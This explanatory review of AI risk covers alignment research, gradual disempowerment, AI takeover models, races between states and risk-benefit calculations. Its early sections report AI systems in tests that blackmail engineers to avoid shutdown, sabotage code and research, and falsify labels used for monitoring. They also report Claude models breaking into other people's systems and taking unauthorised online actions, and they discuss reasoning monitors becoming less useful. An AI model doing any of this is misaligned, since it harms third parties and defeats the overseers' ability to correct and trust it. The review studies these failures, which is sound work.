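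In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes used blackmail in fictional tests, for example to stop engineers from shutting them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training of different kinds, then tested it on scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

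| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging because the training was so unlike the test. The AI in the training examples only gave advice and faced no temptation itself. This training also needed little data. The researchers needed about 28 times as much to get down to 1% with examples that resembled the test.

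The experiments also showed that a model can score well on a safety test and still misbehave in other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike those it was trained on, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and they call aligning superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem".

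Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some of the training carried over and some did not, but it suggests that the successes may not be typical.

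Lindsey also expects some kinds of oversight to get harder. Developers can catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to directly monitor what happens inside a model.

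Some failures have affected real computers. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into other people's systems during security tests, after a setup mistake gave them internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The testers had deliberately turned off safeguards against hacking, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. They are good evidence that training can fail to instil the intended limits, but weak evidence that AI seeks power for its own ends.

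In the same month, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which describes models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. The false labels are a particular concern for anyone who plans to have AI systems monitor one another.

AI may also help to fix such problems. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, and for each found training that improved benchmark scores without making the models less capable. Since Sonnet 4.5 also did well on the test it had trained for, better scores alone do not prove that Claude fixed the underlying problems.

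### Whether an AI ruler would spare people

Thompson argues that people could survive even if a misaligned superintelligence took over. He borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles there as ruler takes only part of each harvest, since villagers who can keep the rest will plant again.

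In Thompson's model, the superintelligence cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. If it seizes everything, it gets S in the first year but only s in each later year, because people have little reason to produce more. If it taxes them, it gets T every year. Taxing is at least as good for it if:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here δ (delta), the value today of receiving one unit next year, measures the AI's patience. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, taxing is better when δ is above 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. An AI that expected to exist for centuries could easily be that patient. Thompson therefore thinks it could backfire to build AI that cares only about the near future, as some researchers have proposed to make it less likely to seek power.

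People might have other protections. If several superintelligences ruled different areas, people could move to the area whose ruler took the least from them. If an AI had only one chance to steal, people could produce barely enough to live on until it paid them in advance.

All of this assumes that people produce something worth taxing. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage, which means that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might leave zinc mining to people and use its computing power for harder problems. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that people's work is worth more than the land, energy and food they use. The number of horses and mules kept by Americans fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but a tractor did the job for less than it cost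 to keep a horse.

Suppose machines could use people's land and energy more productively than people do, so that an AI that seized everything would earn 60 a year from it instead of 10. By the formula, taxing would be better only if δ were at least 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. But δ is always below one, so the AI would do better to seize everything, however patient it was.

Thompson's argument is therefore strongest for the period just after a takeover, when the AI might still need people to run power stations and chip factories. It would need them less as it built robots. Thompson thinks a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal, and that people might be able to pay it to limit damage such as pollution. But people would probably have little to offer an AI that needed nothing from them, and it might still have a use for the land they live on.

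Even if the argument is correct, it is a reason to expect that people would survive, but not that they would be free. Thompson accepts that the same logic applies to slavery, since an owner might provide food, healthcare and education to make enslaved people more productive.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. If AI removed that need, people would also find these systems harder to steer.

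Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. If AI replaces workers and households lose their wages, businesses have less reason to produce what households want, and strikes and boycotts lose their force. Managers may also let AI make decisions they would prefer to make themselves, because a company that waits for human approval can lose business to one that lets AI choose suppliers in seconds.

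Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. If it is relative, people would control a shrinking share of the economy, though they might be richer than ever. If it is absolute, they would struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has always depended on people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined every community that adopted it would eventually run out of believers. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most material, an idea could keep spreading without doing people any good. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 users published conversations with Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. These became part of the training data for later models, and some models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. AI can also displace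 people in private life, because people may prefer a companion that never loses patience to a friend who sometimes does.

Governments also have reasons to automate, because AI can handle paperwork more cheaply than people can and a country that relies on human analysts may fall behind its rivals. Each worker replaced leaves the government less dependent on its citizens, even if nobody is planning a coup. AI could also write laws so complicated that people would need AI to understand them.

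These changes can reinforce one another. Suppose wages fall and voters win a basic income. The government then supports its citizens instead of relying on their taxes. They can still vote, but AI systems choose much of the news they see, and AI companies can use some of their profits to lobby against limits on automation. The basic income solves an economic problem, but it makes voters more dependent on a government that has less reason to listen to them.

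Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not estimate how likely this is or how fast it would happen. They suggest measurements that could show whether it is happening, such as how much money AI systems spend without supervision, what share of major business decisions AI makes, and how much popular culture people still produce.

### Where delegation becomes hard to reverse

Imagine a public agency that decides 500,000 disability claims a year. It starts with 2,000 caseworkers, who can each decide 250 claims a year without AI.

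| Year | What AI does | Caseworkers left | Claims the agency could decide without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarises medical files | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | Recommends decisions, which caseworkers almost always approve | 800 | 200,000 |
| 6 | Decides claims, while caseworkers hear appeals | 100 | 25,000 |
| 10 | Also revises the rules and checks its own accuracy | 20 | Almost none, because the rules have become too complicated |

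Each step saves money, and claimants may get faster and fairer decisions. Parliament could legally end the arrangement at any time, but doing so becomes much harder in practice between years three and six, when most of the experienced staff leave. In year three, the agency could still decide two-fifths of its claims without the AI and train new people. If it switched the AI off in year six, about 475,000 people would still be waiting for a decision a year later. By year ten, the government would have to write simpler rules before anyone could learn to apply them.

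*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar loss of expertise. Crises keep drawing money and experts away from long-term work, and institutions hand more decisions to AI. Rebuilding human expertise then has to compete for funds with AI that already works. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on assumed settings, so they are not forecasts.

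Sahoo recommends protecting some human decision-making even when it is inefficient. The disability agency could keep 200 caseworkers to decide a random tenth of claims without AI. At an assumed $80,000 each, they would cost $16 million a year. The agency could use their decisions to help check whether the AI had begun to reject valid claims, and the caseworkers could train others in an emergency.

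People can reverse automation more easily while they can still do the work themselves. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used crude income estimates to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The calculation was simple enough to do by hand, and lawyers could show that the method was wrong, but it still took almost five years, until 2020, for the government to agree to refund A$721 million.

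### Whether aligned AI would warn its users

Critics of the gradual argument reply that aligned AI would give people better representation than they have ever had. An AI adviser could tell a disabled woman that a new rule was unfair, draft her appeal and find thousands of others in the same position. It could warn voters that the agency was about to lose its last experienced staff. On this view, people would lose control only if they knowingly gave it up or if the AI was misaligned.

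Kulveit and colleagues argue that every AI system could do what its user asked while society drifted away from what people want. Suppose an AI adviser correctly warns a manager that replacing her staff with AI will help to weaken everyone's influence. She may still replace them, because her company could fail if it kept its staff while its competitors replaced theirs. AI that is aligned with a company may also work against the company's customers or employees.

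Better advice could still help people make agreements that bind everyone. Governments made such an agreement in 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, while limits on automation could deprive a country of much of its growth. Warnings would help most if they came early, while workers and voters still had enough leverage to demand an agreement.

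*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another part of the argument, the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Progress might stall if customers ran out of money or unrest shut down chip factories. That could give people time to regain control, but a crisis that severe would itself do great harm.

### Whether people could rightly accept rule by AI

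Rost asks whether a superintelligence that governed better than any parliament would have a right to govern, and considers a favourable case in which the AI is aligned, has authority over only a few matters, and needs people to renew its mandate regularly.

Several political philosophers whom Rost discusses give reasons to say no. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, for reasons they can understand. Citizens who couldn't understand an AI's reasons couldn't tell whether those reasons were acceptable. Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that people can recognise. An AI might weigh everyone's interests equally, but its citizens might have no way to know this. Daniel Viehoff accepts that experts may know more than other people but denies that this gives them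 political authority. Similarly, a doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to confiscate his cigarettes.

Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to AI rule. He thinks an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning if they can judge its record, just as passengers can trust a pilot without understanding aerodynamics. Citizens could compare flood deaths before and after an AI took charge of flood defences. But the AI's record would be harder to judge if it changed many things at once or could influence the figures. People would also have to agree on what counts as success, since an AI might prevent deaths by forcing a village to move.

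In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. In principle, the developer could easily have ended that secrecy by publishing the method. Rost worries more about reasoning that people couldn't follow even with full access to it. Rost expects a superintelligence to reason this way, because limiting it to reasoning that people can follow would remove much of its advantage.

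That may be too pessimistic, since answers are often easier to check than to find. People might be able to check the main reasons for a tax reform that only an AI could have designed. They would still have to judge whether the reform was fair, because no proof checker can do that.

In the oversight of a central bank, one check can make up for another. Parliament can judge the bank by inflation even if the bank explains its decisions badly. Rost argues that such checks could all weaken together under a superintelligence, because each depends on people being able to judge how well the superintelligence is doing.

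Good government by AI systems would not make up for every loss of control. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. By this definition, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Higher incomes and better health would not make people free in this sense.

Some people might reasonably prefer higher incomes and better healthcare to political control. But their children would not have made that choice, so the arrangement would need to remain reversible. A vote every five years would keep it reversible only if people could manage without the AI. The disability agency could do so in year three, but by year ten, removing the AI would leave nobody able to decide new claims.

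## How superintelligence could change power between states

A country could keep its own AI under control and still lose influence because another country's AI was better. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, China had more than ten times Britain's population, but Britain used its steamships and guns to force China to open its ports and give up Hong Kong.

### How a lead becomes power

Population and wealth have long determined how much a country can produce and how large an army it can support. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect access to advanced AI chips to matter more in future, because a country that can run more AI agents has, in effect, a larger workforce. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

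The value of a head start depends on how fast AI is improving. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a state that is six months ahead has about three times as much as its rival. If automated research raised that growth to a thousandfold a year, the same lead would give it about 32 times as much. But if progress then levelled off, the rival would catch up.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could win an ordinary war easily, for example by shutting down an enemy's power grid, but could not prevent nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent retaliation, perhaps by tracking every missile submarine or shooting down every missile.

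### What could keep a lead from becoming decisive

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Spies in the American programme also helped the Soviets to build their own bomb. Slow manufacturing and theft could weaken a country's lead in AI in the same way. An AI system might design a better drone in an afternoon, but the country would still need time to build a factory to produce it.

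Imitation is already narrowing some gaps between states. In September 2026 an American developer reported that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A joint report by the American House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes this finding and accuses Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. Such copying can keep a follower close to the leader, but it stops working if the leader keeps its best models private.

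Stealing the weights would get around that, though the thief would still need chips to run them. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American export limits at the time, so this is not a neutral estimate.

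Nuclear weapons are the strongest protection for a state that falls behind in AI. If it has 300 warheads and an attacker destroys 99% of them, three are left, enough to destroy three cities. The attacker would therefore need near-perfect weapons and would have to trust them without a realistic test. But a state that expected to lose its deterrent soon might put its missiles on higher alert, which would make an accidental war more likely.

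### A race between two states

Suppose two equally strong states can each develop AI cautiously or race. If both are cautious, each gets a payoff of 100. Each state that races adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, that leaves both with nothing. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gets 80 on average, so both prefer joint caution to a joint race.

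If only one races, the result depends on what its lead is worth:

| What the states believe about a lead | Average result of racing alone | Average result of being cautious alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is brief: the leader gains 5 and the other loses 5 | 94.5 | 85.5 | Caution, whatever the rival does |
| It is brief, but the leader could do great damage: the leader gains 5 and the other loses 40 | 94.5 | 54 | The same as the rival |
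| It lasts: the leader gains 60 and the other loses 60 | 144 | 36 | Racing, whatever the rival does |

In the middle row, neither state wants to get ahead, but each is afraid of falling behind. A state should race if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to race. Inspections could prevent this race by showing each side that the other is being cautious. In the bottom row, inspections are not enough, because each state would race even if it were certain that its rival was being cautious. Both then race, and each ends up with 80 instead of 100.

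How long a lead lasts matters as much as its size. If a lead benefits the leader by 5 units a year and harms the other state by the same amount, racing becomes the better choice once the lead is likely to last more than about two years and three months.

States that expect a lasting lead will also accept enormous risks. In the bottom row, each would keep racing until its own contribution to the risk reached 37.5%, or a 75% chance of disaster if both race. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

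Cooperation is easier between real states than in this example because real states can change course. If a year's lead is not decisive, a cautious state can respond to a rival that starts racing by racing too, and the rival knows this.

### Three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect superintelligence to do. The doctrines are predictions, but each suggests a policy.

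According to the dominance doctrine, the first state or company to build superintelligence could overpower everyone else. Automated research would widen its lead and give it new weapons, which it could use to shut down rival AI programmes. People who believe this, and think they can control the system, have a strong reason to race. Some of them, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, hope that the United States could then offer China a deal instead of attacking it. China would accept limits on AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

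Supporters of the extinction doctrine mostly agree about the speed and power of AI, but expect people to lose control of it. The winner of the race would then gain nothing, so they think the sensible policy is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. These two doctrines therefore differ mainly on whether developers can solve alignment in time.

The replacement doctrine includes the view of AI as a normal technology and more dramatic forecasts of automation. According to this doctrine, AI takes over many jobs, but it does not give any state the power to defeat all others, and it does not cause human extinction. If that is right, governments should compete over AI as they do over cars or aircraft, and worry about unemployment and surveillance.

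Many people hold parts of several doctrines, so the categories classify arguments better than they classify people. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that democracies might turn an AI lead into a lasting advantage, put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and described a future in which AI cures most diseases without overturning the world order.

Amadori and colleagues think it is dangerous for governments to hold different doctrines. A state that expects a brief lead may stay cautious while a rival that expects a permanent one races ahead. It may also regard a foreign data centre as an ordinary business and fail to foresee that a neighbouring state would bomb it. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed widely about how destructive the bombs were.

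Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that the American-Chinese race for dominance began largely as a Western story, spread by companies that benefit from it. Chinese developers now talk openly about AI that improves itself. However, jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that they take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that is right, American officials who assume China is already racing for superintelligence could set off such a race.

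### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states can prevent a race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival controls it, so the state will try to stop the project. They also think sabotage is fairly easy, so states have little reason to start a project they can't expect to finish.

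A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Burying the data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still damage it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may by default come to deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and that the threat alone could be enough if states avoid provocative projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this deterrence more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage. They also want governments to put data centres far from cities, allow inspections and promise not to fortify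 data centres. They model that promise on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, which lasted 30 years before the United States withdrew.

The proposal depends on states being able to detect each other's projects. Suppose that, in the bottom row of the race example, sabotage would leave a racing state with a payoff of 80. Racing alone is then worse than caution only if sabotage has more than about a 69% chance of success. A rival with an 80% chance of finding the project and an 80% chance of then disabling it would succeed 64% of the time, which is below that threshold. Detection is also difficult because satellites can easily spot large data centres but not better algorithms, and the same chips that serve customers can be used at other times to train a dangerous model.

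Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that setting thresholds and monitoring rivals are among the hard problems with no purely technical solution. They would treat fully automated AI research as destabilising, but companies are automating it gradually. China might act too late if it waited until no people were involved, but acting now would mean attacking an ordinary company.

Even a limited attack could escalate. A cyberattack on a data centre's power station might also cut off a hospital, and no American president could easily ignore a missile strike on Texas. Nuclear deterrence lets both sides wait, since each can retaliate after an attack. But a state that relies on sabotage has to attack before its rival's project succeeds, so it is under pressure to act on uncertain intelligence. Sabotage may also only delay the project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's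 uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them.

The threat of sabotage is therefore better seen as a reason to negotiate inspections than as a substitute for them.

### What governments proposed in late 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the two presidents had still agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. China's own account of the meeting gives little detail. Keeping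 a person in charge of launching attacks would help prevent accidents, but it would not slow a race to build better AI.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals that differ from what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs points out that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

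Britain wants a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
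- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Openness about civilian models could reduce the suspicion behind the middle row of the race example. But the announcement includes no penalty for breaking the compact and no way to inspect secret military projects. Either would be hard to add because Trump opposes global rules.

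### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of many of their best models. American businesses, including Airbnb and DoorDash, use such models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The House committees regard these releases as a strategy to make other countries dependent on China. They cite an order from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite researchers at a state academy who describe cheap exports that are hard to give up.

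The committees compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own computers. A foreign customer that rents an American model over the internet is more exposed, because the supplier can withdraw it at any time. But users of Chinese models depend on China for new versions, and some of the latest licences require large businesses to negotiate separate terms. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

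The security risk is easier to establish. The committees report that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Defenders can download the same models to test their own systems, but a bank gains little from testing if it is slow to fix its software.

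### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have no company that can build the most advanced AI. They can rent it from abroad, but they risk losing access in a dispute. A downloaded model gives them a fallback. If it can do 80% of what the rented one does, a threat to withdraw the rented one is much less frightening. But they still need chips to run it, and the United States can restrict access to those. In November it tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

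Some of these countries have something the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best processors. Others can offer electricity, minerals or a large market. This bargaining power lasts only until the leaders find a substitute, which superintelligence might help them do. A small country with none of these advantages would do better to negotiate as part of a group.

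Tax may be a harder problem. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year by running call centres for foreign companies, and collects $1 billion in tax on the workers' pay. If those companies switch to AI in their own countries, it loses the exports and the tax, and it can't tax the AI supplier's sales because they take place abroad. It could tax what its own residents spend on foreign AI, but at a 10% rate they would have to spend $10 billion a year to replace the lost revenue.

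Powerful countries may also resist such taxes. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government could instead buy shares in foreign AI companies to get part of the profits, as Norway's public fund already does. But poor countries have little money to invest, and the companies' home governments could freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

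These countries could still gain a great deal from cheap medical advice or teaching. Their people might live better than before while their governments steadily lost influence over the countries that supplied these services.

### When a shift in power becomes a threat

A country can fall behind without suffering serious harm. The American economy outgrew Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and the two countries did not go to war over it. A shift in power becomes a threat when it gives somebody a reason to attack, lets the stronger state dictate to others, or leads governments to give up safety.

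The weaker state can be the one with a reason to attack. Suppose a declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war today over something worth 100, and would lose 20 from the fighting whether or not it won. War is then worth 30 to it on average. If its chance of winning will fall to 10% in two years, war would then be worth −10, and the leading state could take nearly everything. Peace is better for the declining state only if the leading state guarantees it at least 30, but nothing would force the leading state to keep that promise later. The political scientist James Fearon described this as a commitment problem in 1995.

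Nuclear weapons make preventive war less attractive. If the losses from fighting are 60 instead of 20, even a war today is worth less than nothing to the declining state, which does better to wait or turn to sabotage. States have also held back when they had a reason to attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

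A state that leads in AI can also get what it wants from other states without fighting. If it demanded mining rights from a country whose hospitals ran on its AI, that country's freedom to refuse would depend on whether the hospitals could operate without the AI. The danger is greatest where a government has dismissed its own experts and has no second supplier.

Safety can suffer long before anyone makes a threat. Developers might shorten a test from six months to six weeks because a rival is close behind, even if neither government wants a war. In the race example, each state counts only its own losses, but a disaster could also kill people in countries outside the race, which had no say in the risk and would have gained little from either side's victory.

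## How much risk the gains could justify, and how fast to go

Superintelligence could make people far richer and healthier, but it could also kill them. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how large a chance of death the gains could justify. Their answers range from under 2% to over 90%, mostly because they put different values on extra wealth, extra years of life and future generations.

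### Trading wealth against the chance of death

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts from the value people already place on staying alive. American policymakers typically value saving a life at about $10 million, which is $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. The average American consumes about a sixth of that in a year, so Jones values a year of life at six times annual consumption.

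Suppose AI would raise everyone's consumption tenfold, but might kill everyone first, with probability p. Death counts as zero. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. A year of life at c times today's consumption is then worth:

6 + ln(c)

The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so a year is worth 8.3 after the tenfold rise. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × 8.3 is more than 6, so p must be below 2.3 ÷ 8.3, or about 28%.

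Extra consumption may lose its value faster than this. Economists measure how fast with a number called relative risk aversion. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, under which someone who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from the next dollar. If it is 2, she gets only a quarter as much, and a year of life is worth:

7 − 1/c

This makes a year worth 6 today and 6.9 after the tenfold rise, so the acceptable chance of death falls to 0.9 ÷ 6.9, or about 13%. A year would never be worth more than 7, however rich people became.

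That ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life. If AI also doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, then for each year worth 6, people would instead get two years worth 6.9 each, or 13.8 in total. They could then accept a risk of up to 7.8 ÷ 13.8, or about 57%.

| Rise in consumption | Acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 | The same, with lives twice as long |
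|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% | 54% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 57% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 57% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certain death | 14% | 57% |

Jones's own models also consider how long to run the AI. In the simpler one, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. Since a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the expected loss from running the AI for another year is 6% of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10%. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop running the AI once the expected loss reaches 10%. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is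 2% instead of 1%, they should never start. Jones describes both yearly risks as "completely made up".

In the second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking:

| Relative risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
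| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2, the limit is 4.9% rather than 13%, partly because people in this model would get 2% richer each year even without AI. Longer lives also add less than in the worked example, because Jones gives less weight to later years.

### What these calculations leave out

The tenfold example assumes that everybody gains equally. Suppose instead that average consumption still rises tenfold, but the whole gain goes to a tenth of the population, whose consumption rises 91-fold. The other nine-tenths would risk their lives and gain nothing. With risk aversion of 2, the average value of a year would rise only from 6 to 6.1, and the acceptable risk would drop from 13% to 1.6%.

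People would disagree about how much risk to accept even if everyone's consumption rose tenfold. By the same formula, someone who consumes half the average could accept a risk of about 26%, but someone who consumes twice the average could accept only 6%. A government that chose 13% would expose the richer person to about twice the risk she would choose. A surgeon can't justify operating on an unwilling patient by saying that the average patient would have agreed, and developing superintelligence would impose its risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it.

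Counting future generations can greatly lower the acceptable risk. Suppose ten more generations would follow this one, and all of them would reach ten times today's consumption even without AI. AI then benefits only the present generation, while extinction would kill that generation and prevent the other ten from existing, so the acceptable risk falls from 13% to about 1.2%.

Jones's second model does include people not yet born. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. The acceptable risk rises because, if the same number of people are born each year and each lives longer, more people are alive at any time, and the model counts their wellbeing too. But the comparison assumes that death rates would never improve unless we took this risk. If ordinary medicine could halve the death rate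 in a century or two, most future generations would get long lives anyway, and the gains would no longer justify a 90% risk.

The acceptable chance of death is also lower if AI could bring other bad outcomes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a lasting tyranny in which a year of life is worth 3 instead of 6. If risk aversion is 2 and consumption otherwise rises tenfold, the acceptable chance of death falls from 13% to 1.7%. Ruan similarly objects that consumption and survival leave out much of what makes a life good, such as relationships and control over one's own affairs.

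### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between using AI now and never using it, but waiting until it is safer can be better than either. Suppose everyone has 40 years left, AI would raise consumption tenfold, and the risk is 10% today but would be 5% in five years. With risk aversion of 2, each person's expected lifetime utility is 240 if AI is never used, 248 if it is used now, and 259 if it is used in five years.

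About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting looks worse if AI could save them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. If superintelligence ended ageing, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. If p is the risk that launching it kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any p below about 97%.

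Nearly all of that figure comes from the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation would also justify killing 96% of people for certain so that the rest could live 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

Bostrom's more useful results concern timing. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes two percentage points of risk. But Bostrom's model has 2.5% of people dying each year, and four in five of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also costs about two points. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, and the best wait is only eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for other cases:

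| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
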